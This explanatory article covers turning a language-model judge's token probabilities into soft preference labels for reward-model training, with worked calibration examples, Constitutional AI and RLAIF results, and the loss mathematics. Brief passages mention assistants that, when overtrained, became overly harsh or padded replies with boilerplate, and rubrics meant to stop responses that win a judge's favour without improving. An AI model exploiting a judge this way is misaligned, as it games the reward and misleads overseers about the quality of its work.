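# Using a Language-Model Judge's Output Probabilities as Graded Preference Labels

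## Judges, preference labels and token probabilities

A language-model judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually written by another language model. It reads a prompt and one or more responses, then produces a verdict. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong et al., 2024) distinguishes pointwise evaluation, where the judge scores a single response, from pairwise evaluation, where it picks the better of two. Developers first wanted these verdicts for comparing models, but they now also train models on them, a practice known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) traces this practice to Constitutional AI, a method from 2022.

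Before a language-model judge writes "A" or "B" as its pairwise verdict, it computes a probability for each letter. A developer with access to those probabilities can train on them instead of on the letter the judge writes.

### From next-token probabilities to a judge probability

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then gives token i the probability exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j, so the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that each token's probability depends on every token's score, because the denominator includes them all. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

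To get a judgement from a language model, a developer ends the prompt with something like "Which response is better, A or B? Answer:" and reads the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token. Software usually reports these as natural logarithms. Suppose the log-probability is -0.5 for "A" and -1.5 for "B". Exponentiating gives 0.607 and 0.223, which add up to 0.830. The remaining 0.170 is spread over all the other possible tokens ("Both", "Response", a line break and so on). The developer ignores this remainder and divides both probabilities by 0.830, which gives 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. The judge probability is the rescaled value for A, here 0.73.

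Preference labels are often easier to think about as log-odds, log(p / (1 - p)), a scale on which 0.5 becomes zero and certainty becomes infinite. The log-odds of 0.73 are 1.0, which is the difference between the log-probabilities -0.5 and -1.5, because dividing both probabilities by their total doesn't change their ratio. Log-probabilities of -3.5 and -4.5 therefore also rescale to 0.73, although "A" and "B" then hold only about 4% of the probability between them. As a result, a model that was about to write "Neither" can produce the same label as one that was about to write "A".

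It seems rare for both verdicts to be missing from the tokens an interface returns. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solve maths problems and then judge, YES or NO, whether each answer was correct. Commercial interfaces typically return only the 20 most likely tokens, so they recomputed their results under that limit. In the worst of their six combinations of model and dataset, both verdicts were missing from the top 20 in 7 of 4,883 records. In four of the six, this never happened. The models judged correctness rather than comparing two responses, but the prompts are similar enough to expect the same of a pairwise judge with a clear answer format.

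A verdict can take several surface forms, for instance with or without a leading space, so the usual formula sums the probabilities of a set of tokens for each option. Gulati and Wunder found that a naive matching rule would count 765 tokens in one model's vocabulary as "NO", including "November", though the mistake barely changed the results on their data. The code also has to handle cases where one option falls outside the 20 visible tokens. *MoVa* (2025), a project on classifying moral values in text, assigns 1.0 to the visible option. This is harmless if the number is only used to rank cases, but it can be a problem in a training label, because the true value might be 0.999, which has log-odds of about 7, while the log-odds of 1.0 are infinite.

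The label also depends on the temperature T, a constant that divides all the raw scores before the softmax. At T = 2, the log-odds in the example halve and 0.73 becomes 0.62, so the label changes even though the same response wins. Swapping the two responses in the prompt can also change the label (position bias), so many developers query the judge in both orders and average the results.

Token probabilities are one of several sources of graded judgements. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists two others for judges: asking the same question many times and averaging the verdicts, or prompting the judge to write a number. A probability that the judge writes as text, called a stated probability, comes from a different process than the token probabilities, so the two can disagree. Repeated sampling is more closely related to the token probabilities. If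 the judge answers immediately and the temperature is 1, the share of "A" among the "A" and "B" answers converges to the judge probability as the number of samples grows. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning can differ between runs, and the average also reflects this variation.

### Hard and soft labels

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt is better. A hard label is 1 if response A is better and 0 if response B is. A soft label is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7. Checking whether a soft label exceeds 0.5 converts it to a hard label, but the original number can't be recovered from the hard label.

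Hard labels have been the norm. Human annotators often give graded ratings, for example on a five-point scale, but Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that the most common practice is to record only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Lee and colleagues kept their judge's labels soft, in the form [0.6, 0.4], partly on the grounds that the two numbers carry more information than the winner alone.

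*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true probability that one response beats the other. If seven of ten raters prefer A, the estimate is 0.7. AI feedback can also supply such an estimate, but a judge's 0.7 is a ratio of token probabilities inside one model, while the raters' 0.7 is the fraction of a particular group who prefer A. The definition assumes that both numbers estimate the same quantity, which is a hypothesis about judges that needs evidence.

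### From labels to a trained model

Developers use preference labels to train a language model indirectly. They first use the labels to train a reward model, which gives any response to a prompt a single score. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the reward model as often being a pretrained language model with its final output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the responses that won their comparisons tend to score higher than the ones that lost. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply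 the labels. In RLAIF, a judge supplies them instead, and the other steps can stay the same.

The link between scores and labels is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that A beats B to the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and r_A - r_B is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, as Lambert notes, so adding 10 to every score changes none of these predictions. Inverting the formula converts a probability into a gap, which equals the log-odds.

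So 0.73 corresponds to a difference of 1.0 both between the judge's log-probabilities for two tokens and between the reward model's scores for two responses. Because the formula is the same, it is natural to use the judge's probability directly in reward-model training. But the shared formula doesn't guarantee that the difference in the judge's log-probabilities measures what a difference in reward is meant to measure.

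Bradley-Terry gives each response one score, so if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X must beat Z. Li and colleagues point out that judges sometimes prefer Z to X anyway. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle, so a reward model trained on it cannot match all three preferences.

### Calibration, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

One way to test a judge's probability is to treat it as a forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which she predicts a 60% chance of rain. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) formally defines a predictor as calibrated if, for every value v it outputs, the average outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) among the cases with that output equals v. For a judge, the event is normally that a human annotator prefers response A, so the judge's calibration is relative to a set of annotators and could differ for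 another.

Several measures are in regular use, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied five of them to 14 models. Knowing three of them is enough to follow most of the literature, and a small example shows how these three differ.

Suppose one person has picked a winner in each of ten pairs of responses. In five pairs, the judge's probability for A is 0.9, and the person picked A in four. In the other five, the judge's probability for A is 0.3, and the person picked A in one.

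Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the cases into bins by probability and averages the gap between each bin's average probability and its observed frequency, weighted by bin size. The observed frequencies here are 0.8 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.5 × |0.9 - 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.3 - 0.2| = 0.10, where zero would be perfect.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. In the first five pairs, the squared difference is 0.01 four times and 0.81 once. In the other five, it is 0.09 four times and 0.49 once. The total is 1.70, so the Brier score over the ten pairs is 0.17. Lower is better, and in expectation a forecaster gets the lowest score by reporting the true probability.

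AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. Gulati and Wunder define it by comparing cases two at a time. Pairing every case where the person picked A with every case where the person picked B gives 25 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the judge's probability for A is higher in the case where the person picked A, half if the two probabilities are equal, and 0 otherwise. Here 16 pairs score 1, 8 score half and 1 scores 0, so the AUROC is 20/25, or 0.80. Guessing would give 0.50.

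Two other judges provide useful comparisons. The first is the same judge with its probabilities changed to 0.8 and 0.2. The second ignores the responses and always reports the base rate, the overall frequency with which A wins (5 in 10).

| Judge probabilities for A | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

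A judge that always reports the base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that a predictor that ignores its input and reports the overall frequency always satisfies the definition of calibration. Which response is called "A" is arbitrary, so in a shuffled preference dataset the base rate is about 0.5. A label of 0.5 corresponds to a reward gap of zero, so a reward model that fitted that label on every pair would give all responses to a prompt the same score.

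A low ECE is therefore weak evidence on its own, and ECE can even favor the worse forecaster. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) constructs a case in which a forecaster who reports the true probability of every event gets a measured ECE of at least 1/3, while one who always reports 0.5 gets almost zero. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) gives the example of a rain forecaster who is slightly miscalibrated but nearly always right, and who is more useful for making decisions than a calibrated one who forecasts 50% every day.

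Real judges show the same split. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared two kinds of confidence from one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, against human preferences on the MT-Bench benchmark. The confidence the judge wrote as text had a better ECE than its token probability, 0.146 against 0.239. But the written confidence was no better than chance at separating the judge's right verdicts from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.497, compared with 0.658 for the token probability.

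That AUROC measures something different from the one in the toy example. Badshah and colleagues take the probability of whichever response the judge favoured, so that 0.3 for A becomes 0.7 for B, and then test whether higher confidence goes with correct verdicts. In the toy example, the judge is right in four of the five cases at confidence 0.9 and four of the five at 0.7. Its AUROC in this sense is therefore 0.50, meaning that its confidence doesn't help separate correct verdicts from wrong ones, even though its AUROC for predicting which response the person would pick was 0.80.

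In other cases the probability adds a great deal. When Gulati and Wunder ranked Qwen2.5's answers to grade-school maths problems by its bare YES or NO, the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones was 0.582. Ranking by the probability of YES instead raised it to 0.873. Maths answers are right or wrong, so the probability can be read as tracking the chance that an answer is right. When one response is merely better than another, it is less obvious what a probability of 0.73 tells a developer beyond "A is better". Training will nonetheless treat a label of 0.73 as a reward gap of 1.0 and a label of 0.95 as a gap of nearly 3.

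## How constitutional AI and RLAIF make labels from probabilities

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted to train a chat assistant to be harmless without asking people to label harmful responses. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model judge responses against it. They used the model's probabilities as the training labels for harmlessness.

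### Label-making in Constitutional AI

The method has two stages. In the first, an assistant trained only to be helpful responds to prompts meant to provoke harmful content. The researchers prompt it to criticise its response in light of a principle and then rewrite it, and they repeat this several times. They then fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewrites. In the second stage, they train the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on preference labels.

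To get the labels, Bai and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write two responses to each of 182,831 provocative prompts. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model had written the other 140,335 by imitating examples. A judge then compared each pair of responses.

The judge's prompt contains the conversation so far, a principle phrased as a question, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). It ends with "The answer is:", so the judge has to answer immediately. Bai and colleagues used the rescaled probabilities of (A) and (B) as the label.

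"Constitutional AI" used 16 principles to label preferences, with one drawn at random for each comparison. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A few solved examples came before the question, each with its own randomly drawn principle. The judge was usually a pretrained model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so it needed the examples to learn the format.

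The judge compared each pair once, under one principle, so a label of 0.7 is its probability given that principle. Another randomly drawn principle might have produced 0.4 for the same two responses. The reward model's input doesn't include the principle, so it has to learn something like an average over all 16. Bai and colleagues report, as a qualitative impression, that the reward model behaved more robustly with random principles than with a single fixed one.

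The judge labelled only the harmlessness comparisons. For helpfulness, the researchers used 135,296 comparisons in which crowdworkers had picked the better response. They trained one reward model on the mixture, so about 57% of its training comparisons had AI labels. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

### Soft, hard and clamped labels

Bai and colleagues tried both soft and hard labels from the judge, and report that soft labels "led to much better results". They give no numbers for this comparison, which appears in a list of strategies that seemed, on a qualitative reading, to make the responses better and more diverse.

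*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* says training went better with soft labels because they were fairly well calibrated, but it presents this explanation as a suspicion. The paper plots the judge's calibration on a set of test questions, but good calibration there doesn't show that calibration is the reason training improved.

Another possible explanation is that training goes better with less extreme labels. Replacing hard labels with soft ones makes them less extreme and also lets them differ from pair to pair. If only the first change helped, giving every winner a label of 0.7 might have worked just as well. Bai and colleagues don't describe such a run for the judge that answered immediately, but they describe a similar one for a judge that reasoned first.

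"Constitutional AI" let the judge reason before answering because writing out a chain of thought made the larger models significantly more accurate on 438 test comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For labelling, it switched from the pretrained model to the helpful assistant, which wrote better reasoning, and started the assistant's reply with "Let's think step-by-step".

Having the judge reason before answering made its probabilities less useful as soft labels. The reasoning usually ends by naming the better response, so the final answer only repeats that conclusion. The probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and Bai and colleagues describe them as poorly calibrated. A probability of 0.99 at this point mostly reflects how unlikely the judge is to contradict its own reasoning, and contains little information about how close the decision was.

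One remedy is to sample several chains of thought for each pair and average the resulting probabilities. If four of five samples favour A with near certainty and the fifth favours B just as strongly, the average probability for A is about 0.8. Bai and colleagues did this with five samples for each of their test questions, which raised accuracy slightly further. To make the training labels, they used clamping, which needs less compute and moves any probability outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20-80% improved results slightly and 40-60% improved them further, so they used the narrower range for their main results. Without clamping, the trained assistant learned to give more extreme responses. The paper again has no numbers for these comparisons.

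Clamping to 40-60% changes a label of 0.99 to 0.6, which lowers the target reward gap from 4.6 to 0.4. Since nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 before clamping, nearly all the clamped labels must have been exactly 0.4 or 0.6. Like hard labels, these record almost nothing except which response won. The benefit of clamping must therefore have come from making the labels less extreme, not from finer distinctions between pairs.

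This weakens the calibration explanation for soft labels too. If the reasoning judge picked the right response more than 60% of the time, a label of 0.6 was underconfident, yet it worked better than 0.8. The judge's accuracy on the training pairs is unknown. It may have been lower than on the test questions, because both responses in a training pair came from the same model and could be very similar. Still, the clamping result suggests that soft labels worked better than hard ones at least partly because they were closer to 0.5.

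The method worked with each type of label. Crowdworkers compared 24 snapshots of the models and found the assistants trained on AI labels significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels. The version with chain of thought and clamped labels seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version with ordinary soft labels. Too much training made the assistants overly harsh, or led them to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their responses to provocative prompts.

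### RLAIF with labels from both orders

Bai and colleagues mixed AI labels with human ones and didn't isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones. Lee and colleagues, at Google, compared the two kinds of label on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Their judge was the large version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and they trained the smallest version.

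Their prompt starts with instructions and, optionally, a few solved examples. The text and the two candidate responses come next, followed by an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They rescale the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" in the same way as Bai and colleagues.

"RLAIF vs. RLHF" reduces position bias by averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders of the two responses. If the judge gives response A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the label for A is 0.7.

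Having the judge reason before it chooses takes two prompts. The first asks the judge to explain which response is better and, for summaries, lists coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality as things to consider. The second consists of the original prompt, the judge's explanation and the standard ending. The probabilities of "1" and "2" come from the judge's output on this second prompt.

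An explanation that names a winner should push these probabilities towards 0 or 1, as it did for Bai and colleagues. Lee and colleagues don't mention clamping, but averaging over the two orders can also move some labels away from 0 and 1. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.99 in one order and 0.01 in the other, the label is 0.5, the same as if it had given 0.5 both times. With the reasoning prompt on summaries, even the large judge chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, so such labels are probably not rare.

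Lee and colleagues also tried sampling several explanations and averaging the probabilities. This made the labels agree with human preferences less often, whereas Bai and colleagues had found a small improvement.

The reward model is trained with a cross-entropy loss. For a label of [0.6, 0.4], the loss is

-0.6 log q - 0.4 log(1 - q)

where q is the probability that the reward model's two scores imply for the first response. The loss is lowest at q = 0.6. With a hard label of [1, 0], the second term disappears and the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1.

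Human raters then evaluated the trained models. The baseline in the table is the model before reinforcement learning. For the first two tasks, the figures are the percentage of cases in which raters preferred the trained model's response to the baseline's. For harmless dialogue, they are the percentage of responses that raters considered harmless.

| Task and model | Result | Adjusted for length |
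|---|---|---|
| Summaries, RLAIF | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries, RLHF | 73% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, RLAIF | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, RLHF | 64% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue, baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue, RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless dialogue, RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF on the first two tasks are not statistically significant, and raters who compared the two directly preferred each about equally often. RLAIF did significantly better on harmless dialogue. The length adjustment matters most for summaries, which averaged about 160 characters for both trained models and 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated how raters would have chosen between responses of equal length, and note that the estimate depends on their statistical model being right.

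### What Lee and colleagues measured about the labels

These results show that AI labels can work about as well as human ones, but not whether making the labels soft helped, because the comparison changed both the source of the labels and their form. The RLHF reward models learned from the annotators' choices, while the RLAIF reward models learned from soft labels.

Lee and colleagues also measured label quality directly, but they rounded the labels first. A label of [0.6, 0.4] became [1, 0] and counted as correct if the human annotator had preferred the first response. Under this measure, 0.51 and 0.99 are equally good labels. The best prompt reached 78.0% agreement with human annotators on summaries, compared with an estimated 73-77% agreement between annotators. Lee and colleagues used this measure to choose among prompts and to compare judges of different sizes, so they selected their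 procedure for how often it picked the response humans preferred. They never tested whether a label of 0.9 means anything different from a label of 0.6.

The summary pairs in this evaluation were also unusually clear-cut, because Lee and colleagues kept only those where the annotator expressed high confidence. Even without rounding, the evaluation would have provided little evidence about close pairs, where a good soft label should be near 0.5 and a hard label is most likely to mislead.

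The same paper has some evidence that the usefulness of preference labels depends on more than how often they pick the response people prefer. Lee and colleagues compared two sets of labels for summaries, one from a plain prompt and one from a detailed prompt with reasoning. The reasoning labels agreed with people more often (78.0% against 76.1%), but the reward model trained on them was less accurate on held-out human preferences (74.2% against 77.9%). After reinforcement learning, though, raters preferred the model trained with the reasoning labels significantly more often.

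Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy may not reflect how useful the model is for training. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the reward gaps, which affects reinforcement learning, so the two reward models could have differed in this respect. This is only one possible explanation, and the experiment compared just two trained models.

### Direct-RLAIF

A reward model learns from responses that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the language model, its responses look less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. Their alternative, direct-RLAIF, drops the reward model and has the judge score each new response during training.

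The judge sees one response and a request to rate it from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues compute the probability of each of the ten scores, rescale these to sum to 1, and take the expected score:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + ... + 10 × P(10)

Mapping the expected score s to a range from -1 to 1 gives the reward. For example, if the judge gives probabilities of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the expected score is 7.1. Another response might also have 7 as its most likely score but an expected score of 6.8, so it would get a lower reward even though the judge would write "7" for both.

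Here the probabilities interpolate between points on a rating scale, rather than giving the chance that one response beats another, as they do in a pairwise label. The expected score also omits how spread out the distribution is, so a judge that puts all its probability on 6 gives the same reward as one that puts half on 2 and half on 10.

Lee and colleagues tested direct-RLAIF with the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge. On summaries, raters preferred the direct-RLAIF model to the baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary RLAIF with a judge of the same size. They preferred direct-RLAIF to ordinary RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. On helpful dialogue, raters preferred direct-RLAIF to the baseline 66% of the time, even though the judge and the model at the start of training were the same checkpoint.

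Lee and colleagues suggest that direct-RLAIF did better because it doesn't train a reward model, which can go stale and lose information in training. Avoiding position bias could be another reason, since the smallest judge was heavily biased when it compared two responses, and a judge that sees one response at a time can't favour a position. None of the human-rated comparisons tested the expected score against the score the judge would have written, so how much the probabilities contributed is again unknown.

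### Practice at developers in 2025 and 2026

Several developers have since used language-model judges to train their main models. Their technical reports describe rubrics, rankings and written critiques, but rarely mention token probabilities.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Moonshot AI, 2025) describes how Kimi K2 judges its own responses to creative writing prompts and open-ended questions. The model writes several responses to a prompt, compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics, and ranks them. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, the check supplies the reward.

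Some rubrics cover general qualities such as clarity. Others forbid specific habits that might make a judge prefer a response without improving it, such as opening with praise for the question. Moonshot's staff also write rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. The account doesn't explain how the ranking becomes a numerical reward, or whether the strength of each pairwise verdict affects it.

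Other judges in the same project give yes-or-no verdicts, which are hard labels. One decides whether an attempt to make the model misbehave succeeded. Another checks the model's simulated use of software tools against a rubric, and Moonshot keeps only the examples that pass.

Moonshot also keeps training the judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping this will improve its judgement on subjective tasks too. In its report, Moonshot describes this as the judge continuously recalibrating its standards, but "recalibrating" here means updating the judge as the model changes, not comparing its probabilities with observed frequencies.

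DeepSeek has gone further and, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), no longer trains a separate reward model on human preferences to give a single score for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, it writes rubrics for those tasks, and the model being trained evaluates the responses itself. Reinforcement learning improves the model's judging along with its other abilities. DeepSeek reports that this method needs only a small set of human annotations and produces robust scores, but its description of the judge includes no label probabilities or calibration measurements.

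Moonshot published its report on a larger model, *Kimi K3*, in July 2026. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes that model's judge as writing a rubric and then ranking the candidate responses through a tournament of binary comparisons. If each match produces only a winner, these labels are hard too, though the final ranking is graded in a sense. Agnihotri and Kapoor also describe DeepSeek-GRM, an earlier judge from DeepSeek, which writes principles and critiques and then votes over several samples. Voting recovers some gradation from a judge that reasons first, much like the five-sample average that Bai and colleagues tried.

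*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3 and GLM-5, two more Chinese models, among the systems that use rubric-like criteria in training or in preparing data. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. According to the survey, developers often document these practices only partly, so if a report doesn't mention probabilities, that is weak evidence that the developer doesn't use them.

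The shift probably happened because modern judges reason before they answer. Bai and colleagues had already found that when a judge reasons first, the probability of its final token is almost always close to 0 or 1. Developers can still get graded rewards from such a judge by asking it for a score on a rubric or sampling several verdicts, and neither method requires access to token probabilities. However, none of the reports gives this explanation.

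Agnihotri and Kapoor state that none of the reports on DeepSeek-GRM, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 says whether the judge's scores are calibrated. They work for FuturixAI, which builds a calibrated judge, so they have an interest in pointing out the gap. But the Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 reports' descriptions of their judges fit the claim.

They are less accurate about the Kimi K2 report, which names better handling of calibrated uncertainty in the model's answers as future work. In context, their description sounds like a plan to calibrate the judge. Kimi K2's rubrics penalise hedging and reward decisive recommendations, so Moonshot warns that the model may sound more certain than it should.

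Researchers still use token probabilities as rewards. Agnihotri and Kapoor list eight earlier methods that read a reward or score from a model's probabilities, including direct-RLAIF. By their count, five of the eight have been used as rewards in reinforcement learning of a language model, two produce calibrated outputs, and none does both.

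## What the training loss takes a soft label to mean

The cross-entropy loss that Lee and colleagues used is lowest when the reward model's predicted probability equals the label. A label p therefore stands for a particular reward gap, and that gap is right only if certain assumptions about the judge hold.

### The reward gap that fits a soft label

Let d be the reward gap and σ the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, so that σ(d) is the reward model's probability that A wins. Since 1 - σ(d) = σ(-d), the loss for one pair is

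L(d) = -p log σ(d) - (1 - p) log σ(-d)

The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 - σ(d), and the derivative of log σ(-d) is -σ(d). The gradient of the loss is therefore

dL/dd = -p (1 - σ(d)) + (1 - p) σ(d) = σ(d) - p

The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap d is the reward model's prediction, σ(d), minus the label, p. Training therefore increases d when the prediction is below p and decreases d when it is above p. The gradient is zero when σ(d) = p, which happens when d equals the log-odds of the label, log(p / (1 - p)).

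| Label p | Reward gap with the lowest loss | Gradient when the gap is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | -0.10 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | -0.30 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | -0.48 |
| 1 | none (the loss keeps falling) | -0.50 |

The last column shows how strongly a label initially affects the gap between the two scores, when the reward model still scores both responses equally. At that point, a label of 0.6 widens the gap a fifth as strongly as a hard label does. Later in training, the two can have opposite effects. At a gap of 2, the model's predicted probability is 0.88, so a label of 0.6 narrows the gap while a hard label still widens it. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* that hard labels invite overfitting because the predicted probability reaches 1 only at an infinite gap.

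Reward gaps also add up. If A beats B with a label of 0.8 and B beats C with a label of 0.8, the two gaps of 1.39 put A 2.77 above C, which implies a 0.94 probability that A beats C. But a judge that compares A with C directly might give 0.8 again. No three rewards fit all three labels, and the best compromise predicts 0.73 for each of the first two comparisons and 0.87 for the third. A judge can rank the responses consistently and still give probabilities whose implied reward gaps don't add up.

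The loss treats a label of 0.8 as a measure of the difference in reward between the two answers, regardless of why the judge gave it. The label may reflect a judgment that A is clearly better, or uncertainty about which of two very different answers is correct.

### Soft labels as vote shares

Another justification for training on p doesn't require the judge to measure a distance. Suppose a fraction s of some group prefers A, and a developer asks one randomly chosen member. The hard label y is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. The gradient is σ(d) - y, and its average over the group's members is σ(d) - s. A soft label of s gives exactly this average gradient every time.

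Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this for any number of options and work out how much noise the sampling adds. With two responses, the variance of the gradient with respect to the gap is s(1 - s), which is 0.21 when 70% prefer A and zero when everyone agrees.

Hard labels from individual people can still carry graded information. If a dataset contains many similar pairs, each with one person's vote, training pulls the reward model's predicted probability towards the vote share, even though every label is 0 or 1.

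Rounding the vote share s to 0 or 1 makes the gradient σ(d) - 1 whenever s is above 0.5. Pairs with vote shares of 0.51 and 0.98 then get the same label, and for both the loss keeps falling however large d becomes. Using a judge's most likely letter as the label is the same kind of rounding. Sampling the letter at temperature 1 from a judge that answers immediately also produces hard labels, but their expected gradient is the same as the gradient from using the judge's probability as a soft label.

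However, sampling labels from the judge only reproduces the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 but 60% of people prefer A, the target gap is 2.20 instead of 0.41, and adding more pairs with the same error won't correct it.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) requires a label's expected value to equal the vote share, though individual labels can differ from it. For example, if the vote share is 0.8 and annotators can only answer 0, 0.5 or 1, they meet this condition by answering 0.5 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6. Any two labelling schemes that meet the condition have the same expected cross-entropy loss.

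The finer scheme still has an advantage with limited data. Liu and colleagues prove that its Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise, is no higher than the coarser scheme's. A lower value gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data.

They extend the argument to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Using the teacher's soft labels instead of labels sampled from it reduces variance, but any bias in the teacher remains. Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, so the same trade-off applies to RLAIF.

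Liu and colleagues also suggest telling human annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. With that instruction, a label of 0.75 is an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the response. In Constitutional AI and RLAIF, the judge is asked which response is better, with no mention of a population.

A reward model with only one reward gap per pair can't distinguish near-indifference from strong disagreement, even when the vote share is correct. If 60% of people prefer A, the gap is 0.41 whether everyone finds the two responses nearly equal or two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives the reward model two outputs, a mean and a variance, and divides the reward gap by a measure of its spread before fitting the vote share. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic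 Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with an ensemble and tries to match the fraction of its members that prefer A to the fraction of people who do.

### The effect of clamping on the reward gap

Clamping labels to 40-60%, as Bai and colleagues did, caps the fitted gap at 0.41 in either direction. Nearly all their labels became 0.4 or 0.6, but a reward model can still recover some grading, on a compressed scale, by averaging over similar pairs, as it does with individual votes. If the judge favours one kind of response in 80% of comparisons, the average clamped label is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and the best gap is 0.24. If it favours that kind every time, the best gap is 0.41.

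The compression doesn't change the ranking, but it matters in reinforcement learning. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the ideal trained model's probability for each response is the original probability times a factor proportional to exp(r / β). At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of writing A over B by about 58. A gap of 4.6, the target for an unclamped label of 0.99, multiplies them by about 10^20. Clamping therefore works much like a stronger penalty, unless the developer rescales the rewards before reinforcement learning. This could be why Bai and colleagues saw more extreme responses without clamping.

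### Soft labels in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. It defines the reward of a response through the language model's own probabilities:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + constant

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and the constant is the same for both responses to a prompt. The reward gap is then

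d = β [log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) - log(π(B) / π_ref(B))]

The quantity in square brackets, the log-ratio difference, measures how far training has shifted the model towards A and away from B. The cross-entropy loss is the same as before, so for a soft label p it is lowest when the log-ratio difference equals log(p / (1 - p)) / β.

For p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, this is 1.386 / 0.1 = 13.9. The trained model's odds of writing A instead of B would have to be about a million times the original model's odds. These are probabilities of entire responses, so small changes to each token's probability multiply. If both responses are 200 tokens long, it is enough to make each token of A about 3.5% more likely and each token of B about 3.5% less likely.

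The target in the formula also depends on β, so a label of 0.6 at β = 0.03 has almost the same target as a label of 0.8 at β = 0.1. Replacing hard labels with soft ones therefore changes both how far the model should move and how the targets differ between pairs. An experiment that keeps β fixed can't separate these two effects.

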